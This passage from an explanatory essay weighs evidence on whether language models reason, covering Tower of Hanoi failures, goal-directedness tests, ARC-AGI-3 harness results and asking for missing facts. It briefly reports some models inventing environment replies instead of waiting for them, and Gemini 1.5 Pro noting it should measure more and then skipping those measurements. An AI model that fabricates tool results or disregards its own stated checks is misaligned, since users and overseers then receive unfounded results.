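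The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the whole solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before reaching the limit and suggests that they misjudged how many tokens they had. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal moves rather than merely stopping. The first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. The revised version of their paper drops towers of more than 12 disks.

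A correct program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because textbooks and websites have printed the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi many times and a model could write it from memory. Asking for the program tests whether a model knows the method, but a model that knows it might still be unable to follow it through a long series of moves. A model might also be able to produce the moves without being able to write the program.

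Lawsen's other objection was right. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. Lawsen also noticed that the instructions for a block-stacking puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the simulator accepted both.

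In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the disputed experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 actor-agent pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, so length was evidently not the problem. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across without separating any actor from their agent. With three seats there is no such routine, and the solver has to search among very few safe moves.

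One test of whether output limits explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble starting at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make each move with a tool and see the result before choosing the next. This did not prevent or delay the collapse. Output limits may have lowered the scores for the largest towers, but they were not the main reason for failure at eight or ten disks.

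### Small errors or the wrong method

Another explanation is that the models have the right method but sometimes make mistakes in applying it. Lawsen calculates the effect in the simplest case, where each token has a 0.9999 probability of being right, independently of the others. A text of 10,000 tokens then has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no error.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit the data badly, and proposed a different formula. At each step of a long, repetitive task, a model should attend to only a few of the tokens in front of it. If it gives slightly too much weight to the rest, the small errors build up, and at some point a wrong token overtakes the right one. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error in an answer has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion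 to the length c of the task. The answer is correct if the total stays below a threshold. This gives an accuracy of

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2 it reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. Someone who plotted these figures would see a model that copes and then collapses, but the system behind them does the same thing at every length.

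Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks randomly so that the models could not rely on a memorised solution, and they included an explicit rule for choosing each move in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed, following the formula's curve. They take this as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning, because the models did not have to devise a solution.

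The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers made the model follow a particular method digit by digit, the formula fitted the results again. They suspect that, without that instruction, the model had used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, a model may get sums right without having a single procedure for addition, which is close to what Shojaee and colleagues suspected about puzzles.

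Noise also doesn't explain every failure in the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although both solutions begin with the same kind of routine. Su and colleagues found that as towers grew, their model's moves became less like the best moves but also less like random ones. The model seemed to settle on one way of playing at each size, and to succeed only if that way was right. The copies of Gemini that moved back and forth forever, always legally, were not making accidental mistakes either. Accumulated error may well explain why models fail when they are given the rule, but models that have to find the rule themselves sometimes follow a bad plan consistently.

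Software can correct small errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to a language model handled a single move. The software discarded answers that showed signs of trouble and kept asking until one move led the others by a set number of votes. For example, if each answer is right 99 per cent of the time, there is only one wrong alternative, and errors are independent, then with a required lead of four votes the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions.

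Here the harness divided up the task, kept track of progress and caught the errors. The result shows that a model can choose the next move very reliably, but it is little evidence of whether the same model could follow the method by itself. Whether that matters depends on how one defines "reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues count following a procedure step by step as part of reasoning, and they don't allow tools for the same reason that a teacher may forbid software in an exam on integration. Raju and Netrapalli treat carrying out a long series of steps as separate from reasoning. People who understand the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would also make mistakes somewhere in 1,023 moves, especially if they couldn't touch the disks, but they would probably notice and start again from the last position they trusted.

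### What newer models have changed

Models of the same generation have differed widely in how many steps they can carry out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model could complete in one reply, where each step involved looking up a value and combining it with the running result. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models without a chain of thought struggled to complete more than a few.

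Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", meaning the failures Apple had reported. The magazine cites no rerun of the puzzles with these models, and Bubeck said only that it would be interesting to revisit the results. His statement is plausible given GPT-5's earlier progress, but it doesn't establish whether the newer models still collapse on longer puzzles.

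Kambhampati calls how far a model can follow steps its "inference horizon". He thinks this horizon has lengthened unevenly in newer models, mostly without their learning the algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli's formula also predicts that a model with less noise will still fail, but on longer problems. At q = 2, a model with a hundredth of the noise per token collapses at ten times the length, which is only three or four more disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

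A new model that solves every tower of 12 disks would therefore refute the claim that reasoning models break down at eight, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Kambhampati and someone who thinks the model has the algorithm. It would be more useful to keep adding disks until the model fails, then examine how it fails. If the model has the algorithm but slips while carrying it out, it should do no worse with relabelled disks or an unfamiliar starting position, and it should recover when shown its mistake. If it depends on familiar solutions, those changes should make it fail sooner. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants systems to "apply an algorithm reliably" whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

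### Right answers by the wrong rule

All these tests measure a loss of accuracy, but accuracy may not show what rule a model used. Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute used puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a simple concept, such as keeping only the object on top, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. They asked the models to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

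When the grids came as text, some reasoning models got as many right as people did. But the rules they stated captured the intended concept much less often than people's did, and often relied on what the researchers called surface-level "shortcuts". For instance, if the top object happens to be red in every example, "keep the red object" gives the right answers without using the idea of being on top. When the grids came as images, the models' answers were much less accurate, yet many of their stated rules were still correct. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to find the intended rule with text and understated it with images.

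A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer, as the evidence on chains of thought will show. A shortcut that fits all the examples is not exactly a mistake, since nothing in the puzzle rules it out. People avoid it because they know which features usually matter. Adding a grid with a blue object on top and a red one underneath would distinguish the two rules by the answer alone.

### Reading a drop in accuracy

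What a drop in accuracy reveals depends on what changed in the problem. If only the numbers changed, an almost total failure suggests that the model was relying on recall, or on interpolation if its wrong answers are close to the right ones. This inference requires the new version to be as clear as the old one, which can be hard to guarantee, as Mystery Blocksworld shows.

Partial drops are the most common result and the easiest to misread, because a system can average 50 per cent by getting half the versions right every time or by getting every version right half the time. GPT-4's answers about Alice's brother were closer to the first pattern, which suggests that its responses were tied to particular contents. Errors that were spread evenly over all versions and became more frequent in longer problems would be consistent with a general procedure that the system carries out unreliably. GPT-4o's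 scores on the word problems follow a different pattern. They hardly fell when the numbers changed but fell a lot when an irrelevant clause was added, as we would expect if the model relied on templates.

If accuracy doesn't drop at all, the system was not recalling the original text, unless its training data contained the altered versions, as may have happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Alice problem. Interpolation is also unlikely if the numbers are far from any stored case. The system could still be using a template or shortcut, unless the change would make those fail, as adding a remark about small kiwis or putting a blue object on top would.

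## Pursuing an open-ended goal by breaking it into steps

Most of the problems in the last section had either one right answer or a target arrangement and a list of legal moves. A request to arrange a conference trip has neither. The user describes a result, such as getting five people to Lisbon within their department's budget, and the system has to work out the steps. Some people consider success at such requests better evidence of reasoning than any puzzle score.

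A goal is a state of affairs that a person or system acts to bring about. It is open-ended if many different results would satisfy it and nobody has specified the steps. A subgoal is a goal pursued because it helps achieve a larger one, such as finding out the budget in order to plan a trip. Decomposition means breaking a goal into subgoals that, when achieved in a workable order, achieve the goal. For example, a trip planner needs the dates before it can choose flights, and the flights before it knows how many nights the hotel must cover.

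Good subgoals greatly reduce the amount of searching needed to reach a goal. Suppose a goal takes ten choices with four options each, and only one sequence works. Someone who can check only the final result may have to try nearly all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. Being able to check each choice before making the next reduces this to at most 40 tries.

### Writing a plan and following one

A language model can easily write a numbered list that begins "Confirm the dates" and ends "Book the hotel", because such lists are common on travel websites. But the list may not affect what the system does next. For example, an agent could write it and then book the hotel for the dates of last year's conference.

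If a plan guides the system, its behaviour should depend on the plan. The system should start each step only once it has what that step needs. It should check that a step has worked before relying on it, for instance by reading the airline's confirmation to see that all five names are there. When a step fails, it should change only what depended on that step. If the Sunday flight has only three seats left, a system that follows its plan might put two people on a Saturday flight, add a hotel night for them and recalculate the cost, while one that has merely written a plan might still book five rooms from Sunday.

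Sold-out flights are common enough to have their own template, so a tester would do better to use a more unusual problem. For example, the organisers could move the conference to Porto while the workshop before it stays in Lisbon.

The tester could also remove the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) mention in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habits, which run automatically and change little when the outcome is no longer worth having. If the user reports halfway through that the conference has moved online, a system pursuing the goal should stop buying tickets and ask about refunds.

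### From open-ended goals to reasoning

The case for using open-ended goals as a test goes roughly like this:

1. An open-ended goal has no stored solution that a system could retrieve.
2. Without a stored solution, a system can reach the goal reliably only by finding subgoals that fit the case and acting on them.
3. Finding such subgoals and acting on them is reasoning.
4. So reliable success at open-ended goals is evidence that a system reasons.

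The claim about stored solutions is false for many open-ended goals. Nobody may ever have written this team's itinerary, but the web describes many conference trips with the same outline, and a system can fill in that outline by looking up prices. Writing a wedding speech is also an open-ended task, but a familiar one. The argument works only for unfamiliar goals, and it is hard to keep a kind of task unfamiliar.

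The ARC Prize Foundation kept the official test puzzles in its ARC-AGI series private and made each one different from the others. But according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can still train a model for them by having it invent more puzzles of the same general kind, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the successful ones, perhaps by the million. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While checking Google's Gemini 3, it noticed the model using the foundation's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the code. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, though it doesn't show how many more puzzles anyone had generated.

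The claim about subgoals leaves out other ways to succeed. A user may list the steps in the request, or a programmer may have built them into the harness, as in the system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. A system can also succeed by making many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and something reliably recognises a success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one. This is practical for code that a set of tests checks automatically, but not for buying plane tickets, because each wrong purchase costs money.

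Whether finding and acting on subgoals is reasoning depends on which of the accounts described earlier is used. Buckner's lower bound would allow the planner to choose its subgoals by comparing the trip with earlier ones, if it compared the features that matter. Boghossian would also want the planner to take the need for a Sunday arrival as its reason for looking at Sunday flights. Conventional planning programs are an awkward case for the view that finding and acting on subgoals is always reasoning. LAMA, the planner that GPT-5 roughly matched, works out facts that must become true at some point in any solution and uses them as subgoals. Anyone who denies that LAMA reasons must therefore require more than good subgoals before counting a language model as reasoning.

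The argument is therefore much stronger when the goal is of an unfamiliar kind, nobody else has supplied the steps, and the system succeeds within a few attempts.

### Abilities that models leave unused

A system may have every ability that a plan requires and still not use them. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They separate it from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

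GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

Here E[R] is the model's average score on a task, E[R₀] is the average score from random choices, and E[R*] is the average score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A value of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it used its abilities fully, so a model with poor abilities can still reach 1.

They tested this with blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high, using three, four or five blocks at a time. There were four main tasks:

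- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument.
- Cognitive effort: given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers of heights as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: choose such a division and build it, although each action has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
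- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To estimate E[R*], the researchers also gave each model the parts of these tasks separately. One part was to measure a single block and report its height. Each reading was typically off by 10 per cent, or about 0.9 centimetres for a 9-centimetre block, while the average of nine readings would be off by about 0.3 centimetres. The researchers recorded the errors in each model's final estimates. They then simulated thousands of towers by adding errors of the same sizes to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest.

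Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. Suppose the simulation predicts 17.4 centimetres for a model, but the model's towers average 16.8. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

The tests covered eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest goal-directedness, with Gemini 1.5 Pro also near the top. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

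Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but decided to proceed for now. It then built a poor tower using the inaccurate measurements. This is a small but clear case of a model writing down a sensible step and not being guided by it. The length of the text did not explain the drop in measuring. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell well short of what its abilities predicted.

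The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness depends more on the model than on the task. The shortfall could have other explanations. A model might fail to see how the parts fit together, although judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach. Some tasks included a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model might be giving up some accuracy to do so, as people do when they accept an adequate hotel instead of searching for a better one.

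The measurements don't cover reasoning models, because the ones the researchers tried often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A high score would not show reasoning, because a model that measured and stacked blocks from templates could still make full use of those templates. Low scores are more informative, since they show that testing a system's abilities one at a time can't tell us whether it will use them together. For example, a trip planner might compare fares carefully when that was the whole request, but accept the first fare it saw when it also had to find a hotel.

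### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer than the blocks to testing a model on an unfamiliar goal. It is a collection of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but is not told the rules or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, and in the later ones the player must combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

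In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target before the level will end. On some levels, the player must touch a marker that rotates the symbol and reach the target before running out of energy. Refuelling stations restore energy, but each works only once. The player has to discover all of this from what happens on the grid, then find an order in which to rotate, refuel and reach the target.

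The designers took several precautions to keep players from succeeding through luck or sheer number of attempts. In a 2025 preview of the test, a single game could run to 96,000 steps, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The best AI system in that preview, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes as an image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, scored only 12.58 per cent. The full version of ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed. The foundation also had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, to check that luck would not get a player past any level after the introductory one.

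The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, and matching the baseline on every level gives a score of 100 per cent. Because the baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, an ordinary person playing every game would probably score below 100 per cent, even though people have solved every game.

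The strongest models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out. The three highest November 2026 scores on ARC Prize's results page range from 97.7 to 100 per cent, though a smaller model released that month scored under 3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports scores in the foundation's standard harness, which are much lower:

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
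| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses older parts of a long session to make room. The model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

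TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than the same model scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, but the adapter helped by preserving what the model had already worked out. It contained no game rules or subgoals. Good memory is not enough by itself, however. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed its older text in much the same way, but from only about 8 per cent on ARC Prize's list. People who play the games remember their earlier moves, so the adapter may be the fairer comparison with them.

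GPT-6 Astra's notes also look like working plans. In one game it listed three changes to the lengths of coloured mechanisms, in the order it had to make them, and it kept track of unfinished plans. In a separate trial, where it could write and run code, it divided a maze game with guards into parts. It wrote one program for finding routes, then others for combat and for moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize found that once a strong model had worked out the rules, it usually needed about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they could win. A system that won by making a great many tries would have needed more actions.

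The best evidence about what planning contributes comes from *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which took apart a harness for playing games. The model writes its understanding of a game as a program that predicts the next screen. The harness runs this program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions. The model then names a target, which can be an intermediate position, and a search procedure uses the program to look for a series of actions that reaches it. The harness carries out these actions one at a time and cancels the rest as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

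On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent with Schema and 58.7 per cent in its ordinary coding harness. To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check of the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for a series of actions | 59.2% |
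| Description in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check of each action's result | 52.4% |

Removing the step that interrupts a failing plan caused the largest loss. On one level of the game with the refuelling stations, the agent assumed it could use each station repeatedly. Its prediction failed, but it continued with the same plan for 42 more actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, the agent in this version took 58 per cent of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. Opus 4.8 could form good plans but depended on the harness to make it stop and revise them.

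Knowing the rules was not enough for efficient planning either. At the start of another level of the same game, an agent without the search tool had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves. The agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete system took 65.

The search raises the worry about easy tries in a new form. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, so a system can try thousands of sequences inside its own program without adding to its count. But these tries help only if the program predicts the game correctly, and the model had to discover the game's rules to write that program. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding notion of a world model, one that a system can run "offline" to simulate possible futures before it acts. They found no evidence that the network trained on Othello did this. Schema does simulate possible futures, but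 in a program outside the network, much as a person may work out a chess problem on a spare board. Credit for the result therefore belongs to both the model and the harness. The model found the rules and chose the targets, while ordinary software found many of the routes and enforced the checks.

These results make it hard to argue that current models can only retrieve solutions to familiar tasks, but they don't show that the models can handle every kind of unfamiliar goal. Developers could now train models on large numbers of invented games, as the foundation suspects they did with its earlier puzzles. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. A player has to discover what counts as winning, but there is a definite answer, and the level ends when the player reaches it. The trip planner gets no such signal when it has found a good compromise between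 an early flight and a cheaper hotel.

### Long jobs and who divided them up

Another way to test the pursuit of a goal is to give agents longer jobs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a job by how long it takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They recorded which tasks an agent completed and fitted the curve

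P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β determines how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. At t = h the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the agent's "time horizon". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

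A day's work nearly always contains many subgoals, and an agent that lost track of them would seldom finish. But the time horizon doesn't show whether the agent worked out the subgoals itself or was given them. Eight hours of work from a detailed specification may require less decomposition than one hour spent finding out why a program crashes. The argument from open-ended goals also requires reliable success, and a 50 per cent horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time.

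The same problem of credit arises with much larger jobs. According to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days while one engineer supervised. Human programmers had already divided the original code, about 535,000 lines, into files and functions, so much of the decomposition existed before the translation began. The original also determined what each part of the new program had to do. But a translator can't always go line by line, because Rust has strict rules about how a program shares and releases memory. Where those rules required a new design, somebody had to find steps that weren't in the Zig code.

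In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, so mathematicians already knew the main stages of a proof. A proof checker, though, also requires the many steps that published proofs leave for experts to fill in. Much of the work in such a project is finding the missing intermediate statements and proving them in a usable order.

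Both jobs therefore provide better evidence of decomposition on a small scale than on a large one, because the overall structure came mostly from people who had finished their work before the agents started. Automatic checks also reduced the time lost to failed attempts, since a compiler or proof checker can reject a bad piece within minutes. Luck alone still doesn't explain the work, because there is no short list of possible intermediate statements to try in turn. How much credit the agents deserve for the remaining steps depends on whether they or their supervisors proposed them, which we can't tell from the number of lines or days. A log showing who proposed each subgoal would help, as would a second run in which the supervisor gave the agents only the final goal, much as Zeng and colleagues removed parts of their harness.

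### Whose goal is it?

Some philosophers ask whether a language model can pursue a goal at all, however well it chooses its steps. Millière and Buckner summarise two accounts of what this requires, including Patrick Butlin's (2025). He argues that agency depends on sensitivity to "instrumental value", meaning that an agent can learn to choose its outputs for their contribution to a goal that takes several steps to reach. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition, particularly those trained on human preferences or equipped with memory. Butlin thinks that to have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent, integrated set of goals through learning. Most current agents fall short because their designers specify the goals.

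Leonard Dung (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Language models score low on autonomy, because they wait for a prompt, and on efficacy, because they don't act on the physical world directly. An agent that can spend money and book flights has more efficacy than a chatbot, even if both run on the same model. Language models do show goal-directedness, in Dung's sense, in pursuing accurate prediction or reward. Everitt and colleagues instead measured goal-directedness toward a goal given in the prompt. A system could be very good at predicting text yet make little use of its abilities when asked to build a tower.

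Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that intelligence requires a goal and that language models don't have one in any substantial sense. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because a prediction doesn't influence the text it is about. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing for the model to say.

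This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but in later stages reinforcement learning rewards a model for outcomes, such as code that passes its tests. An agent's outputs also affect the world, for example when it buys a plane ticket. Sutton can reply that the rewards usually stop when training ends, so the model no longer learns from the consequences of what it does. The parameters may stay the same, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that an agent can discover what ends a level during a single game and change its actions to suit.

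Even if Sutton is right that models have no goals of their own, they might still be able to reason towards someone else's. A travel agent who doesn't care whether a client gets to Lisbon can still work out how to get them there. A crime novelist can plan a bank robbery in detail without wanting the money. People can work out how to achieve a goal without having that goal, just as they can work out what follows from a supposition without believing it.

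Sutton could answer that the travel agent adopts the client's goal for her own reasons, such as earning a living, and that nothing similar explains why a model would adopt it. This difference is real, and it matters for whether a model has desires in Butlin's sense and perhaps for whether people should hold it responsible for the result. It matters less for whether the client's goal controls the steps, which an observer can investigate by changing the goal. If the user says halfway through that one traveller can no longer fly, a planner trying to get all five people to Lisbon should look up trains for that traveller, check whether they can still arrive on Sunday, and keep the four flights it has already booked.

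## Recognising what information is missing and what to ask

A system can keep track of its goal and still lack a fact it needs. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says their living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre square tiles will cover the floor. The user hasn't given the room's width. The answer is 50 if the room is 3 metres wide and 100 if it is 6 metres wide, so a helpful system would ask for the width or explain how the answer depends on it.

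### From a missing fact to reasoning

The example suggests an argument for using missing information as a test:

1. To reason towards an answer is to keep track of the facts it depends on.
2. A system that keeps track of those facts can tell which of them it lacks.
3. A system that only completes patterns would put a typical value in the gap and carry on.
4. So asking for exactly the missing fact is evidence of reasoning.

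Most of the accounts described earlier fit the idea that a reasoner keeps track of what an answer depends on. Boghossian would require a reasoner to take the length and width of a room to support a conclusion about how many tiles the floor needs, and anyone who does so can see that the length alone doesn't support it. A content-general procedure for finding the area needs both measurements. Buckner's undemanding account fits less well, because a system that compares the room with similar rooms could reach an answer without treating the width as a separate fact, and so might never notice that it was missing.

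Keeping track of the facts doesn't guarantee noticing a gap either. Someone who knows how to work out an area may picture a square room without realising that they have assumed its shape. Failing to ask is therefore weaker evidence than the argument suggests, although psychologists do use word problems with missing information to study how well children understand a problem's structure.

The claim that a pattern completer would insert a typical value needs the most revision. As with the questions about dates and budget for the Lisbon trip, such a system could ask for the width just because flooring shops usually do. A tester should therefore vary what is missing, for example by leaving out the tile size instead, and include some complete requests, for which the system should ask nothing.

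### Asking as a part of inquiry

Asking may not itself be reasoning, even if it is evidence of reasoning. The philosopher Jane Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020) contrasts norms for belief with norms for inquiry, which includes looking, counting and asking as well as drawing conclusions. She imagines wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has and standing in the street to count them. Counting windows is not an inference, and neither is asking someone who already knows the number.

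Deciding what to ask can still be the result of reasoning. Under McHugh and Way's rule for practical reasoning, someone who intends to work out the number of tiles, and believes that this requires the width, comes to intend to find out the width. So asking is a separate skill that draws on reasoning, and a person can have one without the other. A pupil may see what an exam question leaves out but guess because the rules forbid talking. A shop assistant may ask every customer for a postcode without knowing what it is for.

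Friedman has also argued that people shouldn't keep inquiring into a question once they believe an answer to it. A test of whether a system asks for missing information should therefore also check whether it stops asking once it has enough.

### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

A request is ambiguous if its wording allows more than one reading. "Book us a room in Lisbon" could mean a bedroom or a meeting room. A request is underspecified if its meaning is clear but it doesn't give enough information to determine the answer, as with the tiles.

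Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, place ambiguity and underspecification at different stages of solving a problem. The solver first turns the words into quantities and rules, and a request is ambiguous if there is more than one way to do this. The solver then works out the answer, and a request is underspecified if the quantities and rules don't yield a single one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, add that ambiguity is easier to detect because the request contains both readings. Underspecification has no similar sign in the request, and users rarely know which facts a model lacks.

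The distinction matters for testing because people can reasonably disagree about how to clear up an ambiguity, whereas for an underspecified problem, a computer can often work out which questions would help and mark a model's choice right or wrong.

### Sufficient sets

Li and colleagues describe a problem with five components:

- X, a set of variables, such as the length and width of a room;
- D, the values that each variable can take;
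- C, the constraints, which are rules connecting the variables;
- A, the values already known;
- y, the target, which is the variable the user wants to know.

The target is known if it has the same value in every complete assignment of values that fits C and A. Otherwise the problem is underspecified. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turn out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set, k, is the number of missing facts needed to determine the target.

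Their simplest example is about eggs. Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? If x₀ is the number she had and x₁ the number she ate, then

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1.

Many values of x₀ fit the problem, and each gives a different y. Once the solver knows x₀, it can calculate y, so {x₀} is a sufficient set and k = 1. Asking about x₁ would add no information, because the problem already gives its value.

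Huang, Zhang and colleagues use four animals to illustrate a larger k. The solver knows that a hidden animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask about three traits:

| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Some do | No |
| Dolphin | No | No | No |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No |

No two of these traits are always enough to identify the animal. Without the question about gills, an egg-laying shark can't be told apart from a turtle. The same is true of a dolphin without the question about eggs, and of a penguin without the one about feathers. All three together identify any of the animals, so k = 3. Some animals may take fewer questions, since gills alone identify the shark. The paper says that the penguin needs all three, but feathers alone identify it among these four, and it is the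 turtle that needs all three.

The value of k also depends on what the solver can ask about. If the solver could ask whether the animal has a dorsal fin and whether it is a bird or a mammal, those two questions would always be enough.

### How much a question is worth

Some questions narrow down the possibilities much faster than others. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If n possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits, so 16 possibilities give 4 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it.

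Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the 16 candidates into 8 and 8. Either answer leaves 8 candidates, or 3 bits, so the question gains exactly 1 bit. A question that singles out one candidate splits them into 1 and 15. It has a 1 in 16 chance of ending the search, and otherwise leaves log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits. Its expected gain is

4 − (15/16 × 3.91) ≈ 0.34 bits.

Four even splits always find the target, while naming candidates one at a time takes more than eight questions on average.

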